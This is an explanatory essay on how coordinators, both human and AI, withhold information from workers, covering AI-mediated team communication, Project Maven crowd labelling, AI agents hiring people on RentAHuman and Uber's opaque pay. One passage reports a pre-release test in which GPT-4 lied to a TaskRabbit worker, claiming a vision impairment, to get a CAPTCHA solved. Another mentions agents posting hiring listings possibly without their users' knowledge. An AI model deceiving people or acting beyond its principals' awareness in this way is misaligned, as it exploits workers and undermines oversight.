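Halac and colleagues also consider a firm that hides a worker's own terms from her. Each worker has a 10% chance of a guaranteed offer of 5. Otherwise, her bonus is 25 if her colleague got the guaranteed offer and nothing if he didn't. The average total falls to 5.5, and the firm can bring it as close to 5 as it likes by making the guaranteed offer rarer. But 81% of the time neither worker gets the guaranteed offer, so both work for no bonus, even if the project succeeds. Halac and colleagues say this much secrecy may be unrealistic. It would also be hard to repeat with the same workers.

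### Blurring a forecast

Pay offers are the firm's own decisions, but a coordinator also knows facts about the project. In *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, Sinchaisri and Wang (2026) ask how much an AI should tell two workers who must then exchange information with each other.

In one model, two regional managers are adjusting their plans. Each knows whether her region needs more activity or less. A headquarters forecast, which only the AI can see at first, determines how large the changes should be. Each manager also has a private leaning. A keen manager wants a larger change than headquarters would choose, and a cautious one wants a smaller one. The managers make their own decisions, and each wants her plan to be close to the other's.

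In the model, *X* is +1 if a region needs more activity and −1 if it needs less, with equal chances. *T* is +1 for a keen manager and −1 for a cautious one. The forecast gives the project state, *θ*. The firm's target for a manager is *H* = *θhX*, where *h* is how strongly the right response depends on the state. The manager's own target is *D* = (*θh* + *βT*)*X*, where *β* is the strength of her leaning. If she chooses action *a* and her colleague chooses *a′*, her loss is

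(1 − *γ*)(*a* − *D*)² + *γ*(*a* − *a′*)²

and the firm's loss is

½(1 − *γ*)[(*a*₁ − *H*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *H*₂)²] + *γ*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

The first part of each formula penalises missing a target, and the second penalises plans that don't match. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching. The firm and the managers disagree only about the targets.

Events happen in this order:

1. The firm commits itself to a rule for what the AI will reveal about the forecast, and everyone learns the rule.
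2. The AI sees the project state, and each manager sees her own region's needs and her own leaning.
3. The AI sends both managers the same message about the state.
4. Each manager sends a report, which nobody can check, and the AI passes both reports on unchanged.
5. Both managers choose their actions at the same time.

Take *h* and *β* as 1 and *γ* as 0.2, and consider a manager whose region needs more activity.

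| Project state | Firm's target | Cautious manager's target | Keen manager's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1.1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| High (1.3) | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Both kinds of manager want to move in the direction the firm wants, so neither has a reason to lie about her region's needs, but they may have a reason to misreport their leanings. In Sinchaisri and Wang's solution, each manager shifts her plan by a fraction *γ*/(1 + *γ*), here one-sixth, of what she believes the other's target to be. Her own region is as likely to raise her plan as to lower it, so on average her colleague can predict only this shift. A cautious manager would like her colleague's shift to be close to her own target, and she can influence it by what she reports.

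In the low state, an honest cautious manager moves her colleague by about 0.02, which is 0.08 short of her target of 0.1. Pretending to be keen would move her colleague by 0.35, an overshoot of 0.25, so she tells the truth. In the high state, honesty moves the colleague by 0.05, which is 0.25 short of the target of 0.3. Pretending to be keen moves the colleague by 0.38, an overshoot of only 0.08, so the cautious manager exaggerates. Her colleague can work this out and stops believing anyone who claims to be keen. From then on, the managers' reports show which way each region should move, but nothing about leanings. Managers can report their leanings honestly only while they expect a state of at most (1 + *γ*)*β*/*h*, which is 1.2 here, so the AI makes honest reports of leanings impossible if it announces that the state is exactly 1.3.

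The firm can get round this by blurring the forecast. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.01 to 1.35, and each manager is as likely to be keen as cautious. Sinchaisri and Wang prove that the firm's best rule is for the AI to announce the exact state unless it lies between about 1.10 and 1.30, and otherwise to say only that the state is in that range. Managers who hear this expect 1.2 on average, and at 1.2 a cautious manager is just willing to be honest. The firm loses some precision throughout the range, but the managers now report honestly in states between 1.2 and 1.3, where an exact forecast would have stopped them. The benefit grows in proportion to the range's width, but the loss from imprecision grows with the cube of the width, so the firm chooses a moderate range. Blurring would gain the firm nothing if it already knew the managers' leanings or if the state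 could never cross 1.2.

The firm also gains nothing from withholding if matching plans matters a great deal. When a manager learns her colleague's leaning, she can predict the colleague's plan better, which helps the firm. But she also accommodates the leaning, which moves her own plan towards a target the firm doesn't share. This second effect grows with *γ*. A keen manager with a target of 2.3 shifts her colleague's plan by 0.38 when *γ* is 0.2 and by 0.86 when it is 0.6. Once *γ* passes √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the firm is better off if the managers don't learn each other's leanings. It then does best to publish the forecast in full and have the managers report only what their regions need. When *γ* is 0.6, managers would be willing to reveal their leanings honestly in any state up to 1.6, even though the firm would prefer that they didn't.

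The managers see the matter differently, because accommodation is worth more to them. With *γ* at 0.2, the formulas imply that they value learning each other's leanings about five times as much as the firm does. The natural comparison is with managers who talk to each other directly and know nothing of the forecast. They expect the average state, 1.18, which is below 1.2, so they are always honest about their leanings. Putting the example into Sinchaisri and Wang's formulas gives the following expected losses, with direct talk set at 100:

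| What the managers learn about the project state | Firm's loss | Each manager's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct talk) | 100 | 100 |
| The exact state | 99.99 | 104.3 |
| The exact state, unless it is between 1.10 and 1.30 | 99.76 | 100.9 |
| The exact state, unless it is between 1.06 and 1.34 | 99.79 | 100 |

The third row shows the firm's best policy, which leaves both managers worse off than having no AI, though full disclosure would be even worse for them. Hearing that the state is high hurts them because neither can then believe what the other says about her leaning. They would therefore like more blurring than the firm wants. If they could refuse to use the assistant, the firm would have to widen the range until they were no worse off than with direct talk, as in the last row. The firm would still keep more than four-fifths of its gain. So the amount an AI withholds is a poor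 measure of how much it harms workers, at least when they need to be able to believe one another.

The AI can also delay the forecast. Suppose the state can be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the AI will say only whether it is in the lower half, where it averages 0.5, or the upper half, where it averages 1.5. In the lower half, a cautious manager whose region needs more activity has a target of −0.5, so she wants less activity. If she hears "lower half" before she reports, she will misreport what her region needs. If she has to report first, she must also consider the upper half, where her target is +0.5 and her colleague will respond to her report three times as strongly. On balance, she then does better by reporting honestly. The AI can release its information afterward, and everyone ends up knowing everything that was reported. Interviewers benefit from the same order when they score a candidate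 before seeing one another's scores.

The gains from such designs are often small. Sinchaisri and Wang computed a case in which the state runs from 1 to 2, the managers always agree with the firm on direction, and *γ* is 0.3. Full disclosure reduced the firm's loss by about 3.3% compared with direct talk. The best blurring reduced it by a further 0.07%, and letting the AI choose what to pass on from each report took off another 0.02%. Design mattered more when cautious managers sometimes wanted the opposite of the firm. With states from 0 to 2 and *γ* at 0.9, a designed forecast improved on full disclosure by about 4.9%, and selective forwarding added 2.0%. The designed forecast raised the managers' average loss by about 3.7%, and selective forwarding brought that increase down only to 2.6%. The gain from forwarding in this case came from extra information about the project that the AI released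 after the reports, not from hiding anything a manager had said.

A firm may not need to blur its forecast if the same managers work together on more than one project. If a cautious manager pretends to be keen, her colleague will treat her as keen on the next project too. When everyone expects later states to be low, this deters her from pretending, and the firm can publish the whole forecast from the start.

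The AI in this model has the same aims as the firm, so there is no agency loss, and a deployer cannot use the results to predict what an AI with other aims would do. Everyone also knows the disclosure rule, so the managers, unlike the two shifts in the Saturday trick, lack the information the AI withholds but are never deceived about it. A human go-between with the same information and ability to stick to a rule could do everything the AI does here. Sinchaisri and Wang also assume that, where several patterns of reporting are possible, the managers settle on the one that suits the firm best. Real managers might not, and nobody has yet tested the model with real people.

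### Should an AI show people its predictions?

There is experimental evidence on a simpler case, in which one person works with an AI and both want the right answer. The main argument for withholding here is that people may stop thinking for themselves once they have seen a confident prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this argument on fact-checking.

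Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rated as 70% likely to be true really were true.

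In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, and following the AI would have made them right 73.3% of the time. When the AI rated a statement 50% likely to be true, people were right about 62% of the time, so they had or found information that its estimate did not reflect. But when it rated a statement below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. They trusted their own judgement too much, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

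People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement that it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. Whether this justifies withholding depends on the shape of the curve that relates people's accuracy to the estimate they see. Blurring replaces several estimates with their average. If the curve bends upwards, people are less accurate overall when they see this average than when they see the separate estimates. If effort falls enough as the AI becomes more confident, part of the curve bends downwards, and blurring estimates in that part improves accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues found that the curve bent upwards, or close to it, so the AI should reveal its full estimate whenever a person makes the decision.

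They used the curve to predict how five policies would perform. Under "automation", the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Under "stoplight", people see only one of three possible estimates, equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true".

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Automation, people see the AI's estimate | 75.1% |
| Automation, people don't see it | 74.8% |
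| No automation, people see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| No automation, stoplight | 73.2% |
| No automation, people don't see the estimate | 67.3% |

In the second stage, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of the five policies. Accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction under every policy, and the policies compared with one another as predicted. Hiding the AI's estimate clearly reduced accuracy when people had to decide every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the rest made no detectable difference, because an estimate near 50% gives them very little information. The stoplight did about as well as the full estimate.

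GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would be confidently right about more of these statements, leaving fewer for people to decide. The result does not contradict Sinchaisri and Wang either. A fact-checker has no colleague to influence and nothing to gain from exaggerating, so the experiment leaves out their firm's reason for blurring its forecast. The experiment does test the argument from laziness, and on this task people's effort fell too little to make withholding worthwhile.

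An experiment with professional recruiters supports that argument. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters with a less accurate AI assistant paid more attention and made better decisions than those with a more accurate one. A deployer whose staff respond this way could gain by telling them less than the AI knows, even though everyone wants the same result.

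## Crowd workers who were not told what their tasks were for

Many people who do paid tasks online don't know which firm they work for or what it wants, unlike the managers in Sinchaisri and Wang's model, who know both but may not see the whole forecast. In crowd work, a website splits a large job into tasks that take seconds or minutes and gives them to many people, most of whom never meet. In 2017, some of these workers helped train software for American military drones without knowing it.

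### Labelling images for Project Maven

Project Maven is a Defense Department programme that uses machine learning to sort drone video. Air Force analysts had thousands of hours of footage and wanted software that could pick out objects in it. Google took on part of the work. Such software learns to tell a building from a tree by studying images that people have already labelled, and The Intercept (2019) used leaked emails to reconstruct how Google got those labels. In October 2017, Google sent raw overhead images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a crowd-work company later renamed Figure Eight. CrowdFlower's workers marked the objects, and engineers improved the guidelines over the following month as results came in.

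Workers on the platform usually saw an image, some instructions and perhaps a general reason for the task. One former worker gave the example of drawing boxes around a product "to help machines recognize it". Those who labelled the Maven images did not know they were working for Google, or that Google was working for the military. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed this to a reporter at a trade show in September 2018. He said customers could identify themselves to workers but mostly stayed anonymous. Another former worker said the platform named the client in only a few cases, typically academic studies.

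People designed this information gap, with no AI involved. Figure Eight was the broker between Google and the workers, and its ordinary settings were enough to keep the workers from knowing what their tasks were for. The gap is therefore not evidence that Google asked for special secrecy.

The Maven contract became public in March 2018, when The Intercept and Gizmodo reported it. The crowd workers' part became public only in February 2019, sixteen months after Google had sent the images. When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still contributing, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not reply. Pleskow had said earlier that he knew of no discontent among the workers. In March, The Intercept (2019) reported on an email in which a Google executive wrote that the company was handing the project over to another contractor in line with its AI principles and contractual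 commitments. A spokesperson would only repeat the email.

When Google's own employees learned about Maven, several resigned and many more protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Executives had told staff that it was worth $9 million, while internal documents showed that it was expected to grow to $250 million. Gizmodo contrasted these relatively well-paid employees with the crowd workers, who "did not and could not know what they were building". Knowledge was probably not the only difference between the two groups. Google would have struggled to replace its engineers, whereas a labeller who refused might have been one of thousands and made no difference to the project, though she would still have kept her own work out of it.

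### Refusing, warning and correcting

A labeller could not have worked out the purpose from the task, because Figure Eight did similar labelling for driverless cars, and outlining a building is much the same job whoever wants it. Someone who objects to military work may therefore do it without knowing it, and so have no chance to refuse. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial.

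Many people make things without knowing how others will use them. A steelworker cannot trace every beam, and a client may find a new use for a set of labels years later. This is a good reason not to make firms predict every use of a worker's output, but it does less to justify withholding a purpose the client already knows. Google knew about the military contract before it sent the first image and could have told the workers in one line of the instructions.

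Workers who don't know what their task is for also can't point out mistakes that are visible only to someone who does. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The army told people only what their own jobs required, so workers at the uranium purification plant in Oak Ridge did not know how a bomb worked. They planned to handle purified uranium in water much as they handled ordinary uranium. Water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of uranium can start a chain reaction, and the plant could have had a fatal accident. After a visiting physicist noticed the danger, the army let Feynman explain the physics, and the plant's engineers redesigned it.

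Feynman also told a story about young army recruits at Los Alamos who fed punched cards into calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. After he got permission to tell them, they worked through the night and invented better methods. They solved nine problems in three months, after taking nine months to solve the previous three. The group also began running several problems at once, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement, and Feynman may have embellished the story.

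Still, the army had a serious reason for its rule, because a spy can pass on only what he knows, and the Manhattan Project did have spies. Privacy is another reason to divide work. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues designed CrowdMask (2017), a system for images that may contain private details, such as a name on a document. It cuts an image into small segments and shows them to different workers, who flag anything sensitive before the system shows anyone a larger piece. No worker needs to see the whole image, and the person in it would have less privacy if one did.

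CrowdMask also partitions information, but it hides the data, and requesters using it could tell workers exactly why they are looking at it. The Maven labellers saw the data but were not told its purpose. Security might have justified hiding the project's name or what the drones were looking for. It is harder to see how an enemy would have gained from a notice that the work was for a military customer, which would have given workers enough information to refuse. The client might then have had to pay more or wait longer for its labels, but that should be treated as a commercial reason for silence rather than a security one.

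### How crowd workers find one another

Crowd workers have built some of the missing connections themselves. The best-studied examples come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where clients, known as requesters, post small tasks. *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds*, an essay by Turkopticon's makers, Irani and Silberman, describes the marketplace as one that "works by keeping worlds apart". A requester could refuse to pay for work and still keep it. Each refusal lowered the worker's approval rating, which other requesters used to decide who could take their tasks. Workers had no comparable record of requesters.

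Lilly Irani and Six Silberman asked workers what they would put in a bill of rights. Of the 67 who answered, 35 said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Irani and Silberman then built Turkopticon, a browser extension that puts a button beside each requester's name. A worker who points at it sees how others have rated that requester for communication, generosity, fairness and promptness, and can follow a link to their written comments. Irani and Silberman's 2013 paper, *Turkopticon*, reported more than 7,000 installations. Notes that Turkopticon published that September listed 18,170 downloads in just over a year.

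Turkopticon needed reviews to be useful, so Dolores Labs, a crowd-work company, paid workers to write the first 300. It hoped that better-informed workers would make the market fairer. Dolores Labs later became CrowdFlower and then Figure Eight, the company that labelled images for Maven. Turkopticon also withholds some information. It partly hides reviewers' email addresses so that requesters can't retaliate, but it links each person's reviews so that readers can judge whether to trust them, since some requesters try to review themselves. The project has since moved from software to worker-led organising, according to Irani's later history, *Turkopticon*.

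None of the recurring complaints that Irani and Silberman list is about the purpose of the tasks. Perhaps most workers cared more about getting paid. But people also seldom complain about things they don't know about, and nobody had told these workers about a case like Maven.

Mechanical Turk offered no way for workers to contact one another, a problem that the European Union's Platform Work Directive addresses for some platforms. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) showed that crowd workers still help one another with paperwork, pass on good tasks and sometimes do the work together, but its fieldwork could not show how common this was. For *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) posted a task on Mechanical Turk to map all the contacts among its workers.

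The task paid $1 and took about ten minutes. Each worker chose a nickname, answered some questions and then swapped nicknames with any other workers she knew, through any channel. To add a link to someone on the map, she had to type in that person's nickname, which she was unlikely to know unless they had been in touch. The researchers encouraged workers to add links by offering a look at the map rather than money, because paying for links would have rewarded people for inventing them.

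In August and September 2015, 10,354 people completed the task, which was probably close to everyone active on the site. Of these, 1,389 (13.4%) had a link to anyone else. They reported 5,268 links, about one for every 10,000 of the more than 53 million possible pairs. But 994 people formed one connected group, so news could in principle travel between any two of them. About 90% of the links involved online forums that workers had set up outside Amazon's site, much as Uber drivers use their own forums.

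The 13.4% figure probably understates how many workers could have received a warning. More than half of those with no links used a forum, where they could read others' posts without knowing anyone. Connected workers also had slightly higher approval ratings and tended to find the mapping task sooner. Yin and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and successful workers may stay longer and meet more people.

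The results may not apply well to Figure Eight, because nearly nine in ten people on the map lived in the United States, while Figure Eight had many workers in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. On Mechanical Turk, workers outside the United States were slightly more likely to have a contact, but most of those who did belonged to small separate groups, where a warning would not have spread far.

Even if all the Maven labellers had been able to talk to each other, they might not have discovered what their work was for. By comparing their tasks, they would have learned that somebody wanted many buildings marked in aerial images. They might have suspected a military client, but none of them knew anything that would have confirmed it. Ana, Ben and Chloe, by contrast, had enough information between them to work out that the furniture maker planned to close its depot. Although lateral communication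 works very well for identifying clients who don't pay, it can't reveal a fact that the client has kept from every worker, so confirmation of Maven's purpose had to come from leaked emails and an executive at a trade show.

### When an AI agent is the client

The first well-known case of an AI misleading someone it had hired came from a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, used the model to get help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker was asked to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

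In this test, a human researcher operated a web browser for GPT-4, which could not use one itself. The researcher also suggested TaskRabbit when the model got stuck, and prompted it to reason out loud. There, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse, which it then came up with itself. The test is therefore weak evidence that the GPT-4 of 2023 could have hired anyone by itself, but good evidence that it chose to deceive the worker once the question came up. At Figure Eight, the labellers were never told who the client was, but nobody lied to them.

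Agents can now hire workers with much less help. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets them post tasks, choose workers and arrange payment through software. Its founder's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes letting AI agents "allocate and orchestrate global labor".

Workers there learn little about who is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings on 20 February and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software. The site's data labelled all 99 as posted by a "human". Some people do post through such channels, so a few of the labels may have been right, but a worker could not tell which. One account posted under three names, which would make it hard for workers to build the kind of record that Turkopticon keeps.

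Crowd workers learn even less about purpose, because listings give instructions but not the aims behind them. One automated system posted seven listings that asked people to phone an organisation and report what they heard, and its software collected the answers. Seven more listings, for programming and design, came from an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently an AI assistant in a programmer's code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the programmer may not have known about these listings, and so may have been as uninformed as the workers, but they could not rule out that a person had posted them.

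Workers have to reveal much more about themselves. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings as of 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. About 31% asked for proof of the worker's identity and 37% for a photo. Labels identified the client as an agent or bot in 72 listings and as a human in 676, but users or the platform assign these labels and outsiders cannot check them. Three-quarters of the agent-labelled listings asked for action in the physical world, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of the human-labelled ones. YeckehZaare treats this difference only as a hypothesis, because he chose the comparison after seeing the data and the 72 listings came from 20 names.

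People who run or use AI agents still seem to post most of the listings, according to the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). That October, someone was paid $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", but the offer came from an artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and the listing gave no reason for the task.

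It is hard to tell how much work gets done. RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026, roughly a thousand for every listing that YeckehZaare examined in May. Clients had already cancelled just over half of those listings. In the February data, 37 listings were marked "completed", but 35 of them had no worker on record. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some clients get the work done during the application stage and never pay. One of the two applied for a task, did it and heard nothing back. Clients can also close a listing by hand, so some of the 35 may have been abandoned or filled elsewhere.

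Reporters found little paid work on the site. Artificial Studio (2026), a software vendor and so a weak source, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that contacted hundreds of users and found none who had ever received a job. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes two days that Reece Rogers of *WIRED* spent on the site. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. He could see that this was advertising, and he hesitated. The agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

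More worryingly, an agent could divide a harmful project among many people, each of whom sees only a harmless errand. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) discusses who would be responsible for the result. The agent has no legal identity, the workers would not have known what they were part of, and the platform may disclaim responsibility in its terms. Neither study of the listings found such a project, but neither could have, because a listing does not show what larger job it belongs to. Whoever deployed the agent is the obvious person to hold responsible, if they can be identified.

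## Uber's dispatch system and what drivers could see

Uber drivers know what their work is for, unlike the people who labelled images for Project Maven. But for years they had to accept each trip without knowing where it would end or what it would pay, and even now they may not know how much of the passenger's payment Uber keeps. The coordinator is Uber's dispatch system, the software that offers trips to drivers, and the deployer is Uber. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for the use of software to assign, monitor, pay or discipline workers. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers.

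### A trip in 2015

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) gave the first detailed account of what drivers could and could not see. From December 2014 to September 2015, the researchers followed five online driver forums and collected about 1,350 posts, emails and other items. They also interviewed seven drivers at length. Drivers who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers, so the study is weak evidence of how common any complaint was. It is better evidence of how the app worked, because the same rules applied to drivers who never posted.

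A typical trip in the United States went like this:

1. A passenger requested a car, and the system offered the trip to a driver nearby.
2. The driver had about 15 seconds to accept. She could see where to collect the passenger, but not the destination or the fare.
3. She learned the destination after she had picked the passenger up.
4. The passenger paid Uber by card. Uber took a booking fee and a commission, usually 20% to 30%, and passed on the rest.

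At no point did she see what the system was offering other drivers.

A driver in Raleigh said he might drive for 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. In Savannah, where the minimum fare was $5, Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the other $4, so a trip like that paid the driver at most $3.20 before fuel. Drivers could refuse trips, but Uber expected them to accept 80% or 90% of requests, and those who cancelled unprofitable trips risked losing their accounts.

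Drivers could see more about demand. When requests exceeded the supply of cars in an area, Uber multiplied the fares there, which it called surge pricing, and showed the area on a coloured map. But the multiplier depended on the passenger's location, so a driver who went to an area where fares were 3.5 times the usual rate might get a request from the next area, at 1.5 times. Drivers also couldn't see how many others were following the map, and sometimes so many headed for the same place that the surge ended by the time they got there.

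Uber also messaged drivers that demand was high or soon would be. Rosenblat and Stark noticed that it often used the same language for measurements of current demand and for guesses about the coming weekend. When one driver complained that a night advertised as the biggest of the year was very slow, a support worker replied that such predictions were "never going to be 100% accurate". The prediction may have been an honest mistake, but the driver bore the loss because Uber did not pay for time spent waiting.

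### The case for hiding the destination

Hiding the destination can protect passengers, because drivers can't refuse them over the neighbourhood they are going to. It can also increase the number of trips. Romanyuk and Smolin (2019), in *Cream Skimming and Information Design in Matching Markets*, model a platform where drivers are busy for a fixed time after accepting a trip and passengers give up after one refusal. Drivers who can see everything turn down less attractive trips to stay free for better ones, which is called cream skimming.

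Suppose a town has 100 drivers and 80 requests an hour, and every trip keeps a driver busy for an hour. Half the trips are good, worth $20 to the driver after costs, and half are poor, worth $4.

If drivers can tell which trips are poor, they refuse them. Drivers then complete 40 trips an hour and earn an average of $8 an hour each (40 × $20 ÷ 100). Each driver is better off refusing, because a poor trip pays $4 for an hour that is otherwise worth $8.

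If the system hides the difference, a request is worth $12 on average and drivers accept every one. There are 80 trips an hour, and the average driver earns $9.60. Twice as many passengers travel as when drivers can see the difference, and the drivers are better off.

The drivers could have earned the same $9.60 an hour with full information by agreeing to take every trip, but each would have been tempted to break the agreement. With 80 drivers busy, the other 20 share 80 requests an hour, so each gets four an hour, two of them good. A driver who held out for good trips would wait half an hour on average, then earn $20 for an hour's work, which averages $13.33 an hour. When everyone does this, 60 drivers are waiting at any time and each driver averages $8 an hour.

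Drivers do not always gain from this secrecy. Suppose a poor trip costs the driver $4 instead of earning her $4. With full information, drivers still refuse poor trips and earn $8 an hour. If the system hides which trips are poor, drivers still accept everything because the average request is worth $8, but they earn $6.40 an hour. Passengers gain at the drivers' expense, and so would a platform that took a commission on every trip. Romanyuk and Smolin leave commissions out of their model and have the platform weigh passengers' benefits against drivers'.

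Drivers also differ from one another. One who has to collect a child from school might lose $25 on a poor trip, so she would lose an average of $2.50 per request if she accepted them without seeing the details. She would refuse them all, including the good trips. Romanyuk and Smolin prove that, for many mixtures of drivers, the best policy is to describe the least attractive trips exactly and group the best ones with the middling ones. Uber could do this by flagging trips to remote places. If enough drivers find few trips worthwhile, full disclosure is best. The model therefore supports hiding some details but does not show that Uber was right to hide every destination.

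The argument also assumes fixed prices. At the time, Uber paid drivers a set rate per mile and per minute, apart from surges, so it could not make a poor trip more attractive by paying more for it. If every trip in the first example were worth the same $12 to a driver, she would have no reason to refuse any, and the platform would lose nothing by showing her everything.

Drivers also have reason to hide information from the system. Uber and Lyft let them name an area they are willing to drive towards, which helps a driver on her way home. The 2020 paper *Matching Queues, Flexibility and Incentives* points out that a driver who would go anywhere may pretend to be choosy if that gets her a better match. In 2019 Uber experimented with taking 30% off the earnings of drivers who named an area and sharing the money among those who didn't.

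### From a fixed commission to a variable one

Uber has since moved towards "upfront" pricing, in which it sets one price for a trip in advance and shows drivers what they will earn before they accept. This gives drivers much of the information they complained about lacking in 2015, but their pay no longer follows a published rate that they can check.

Uber changed its pricing at different times in different places. Many American markets switched in 2022, but *FairFare* (2025), which describes a tool for pooling drivers' records, found no public timetable of the changes. Uber also says on its website that it may test prices in ways it does not describe. Colorado has passed a law requiring platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

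In Britain, Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%, so drivers could work out the passenger's fare from their own pay. In February 2023 it announced "dynamic" pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately. Uber removed the passenger's fare from drivers' weekly reports and banned drivers from asking passengers about it.

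| | United States, 2015 | Britain after the 2023 change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay, before she accepts | Hidden | Shown |
| How Uber calculates her pay | Rate per mile and minute, times any surge | Partly undisclosed |
| Uber's share of the fare | Known commission, plus fees | Hidden for each trip; weekly average shown since about the start of 2025 |
| Offers to other drivers | Hidden | Hidden |

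In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues used data protection law to find out what happened to drivers' pay. People in Britain and the European Union can demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made these requests for 258 British drivers, and Uber typically sent back more than 40 files for each driver. The files covered over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They included passengers' fares, which the app no longer showed drivers, but the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times.

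After inflation, average pay per hour that drivers were available fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, or about 14%. Uber prefers to count only time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. By that measure, pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from longer waits between trips. These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

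Uber's share of the fare now varied widely. Uber took more than half on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its median share rose from 25% to 29%, but the mean stayed at 25%. In response to earlier press reports that Uber took as much as 47%, a spokesman had said this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for many years. Binns and colleagues accept that their mean is consistent with this.

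Even with a stable average commission per trip, Uber can keep a larger share of total fares, because it took a higher percentage of the more expensive ones. If it takes 15% of each of two £10 fares and 45% of a £40 fare, the three percentages average 25%, but Uber keeps £21 of the £60, or 35%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's revenue per driver-hour, after paying the driver, was 38% higher in 2023–24 than in the period from January 2020 to February 2022. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of dynamic pricing, since the earlier period includes the worst of the pandemic and a year when, according to their data, the commission was still 20%.

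The evidence that pay became unpredictable is more mixed than Binns and colleagues suggest. They trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts, such as its length and the time of day, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, which is far worse than guessing. They infer that drivers' knowledge of which trips pay well was no longer useful. However, a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024. If dynamic pricing had erased the old pay patterns, those models should have failed too, so the score of −54 may partly reflect an unstable model. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, which suggests that drivers could eventually learn the new system.

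The 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and those with grievances may have been more likely to volunteer. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing. Drivers at a workshop for the study blamed a recruitment drive for much of their waiting time, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Kala (2025), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, deals with this problem by comparing American markets that adopted algorithmic pay at different times in 2022, so changes affecting the whole country largely cancel out. Average pay per trip fell in those markets too and varied more between drivers, but matching between drivers and passengers became more efficient.

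### Pay set for one driver at a time

The law professor Veena Dubal thinks the problem goes deeper than Uber's share. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) draws on several years of fieldwork with drivers who were organising for better conditions. Dubal uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" to mean paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and detailed data on location, behaviour, demand and so on. She argues that a firm that knows its workers well can pay each of them as little as they will accept, much as a shop that knows its customers well can charge each of them as much as they will bear, and that the workers can only guess how the firm set their pay. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, similarly describes dynamic pay as continually testing what rates workers will accept.

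Dubal's definition covers how a firm hands out work as well as what it pays for each job. Two drivers on the same rate earn different amounts per hour if one gets steady trips and the other has to wait. She argues that such differences conflict with the principle of equal pay for equal work, and she wants a ban that workers cannot sign away. Transparency alone would not meet Dubal's objection, because a driver could know how Uber had calculated her pay and still earn less than a colleague for the same work.

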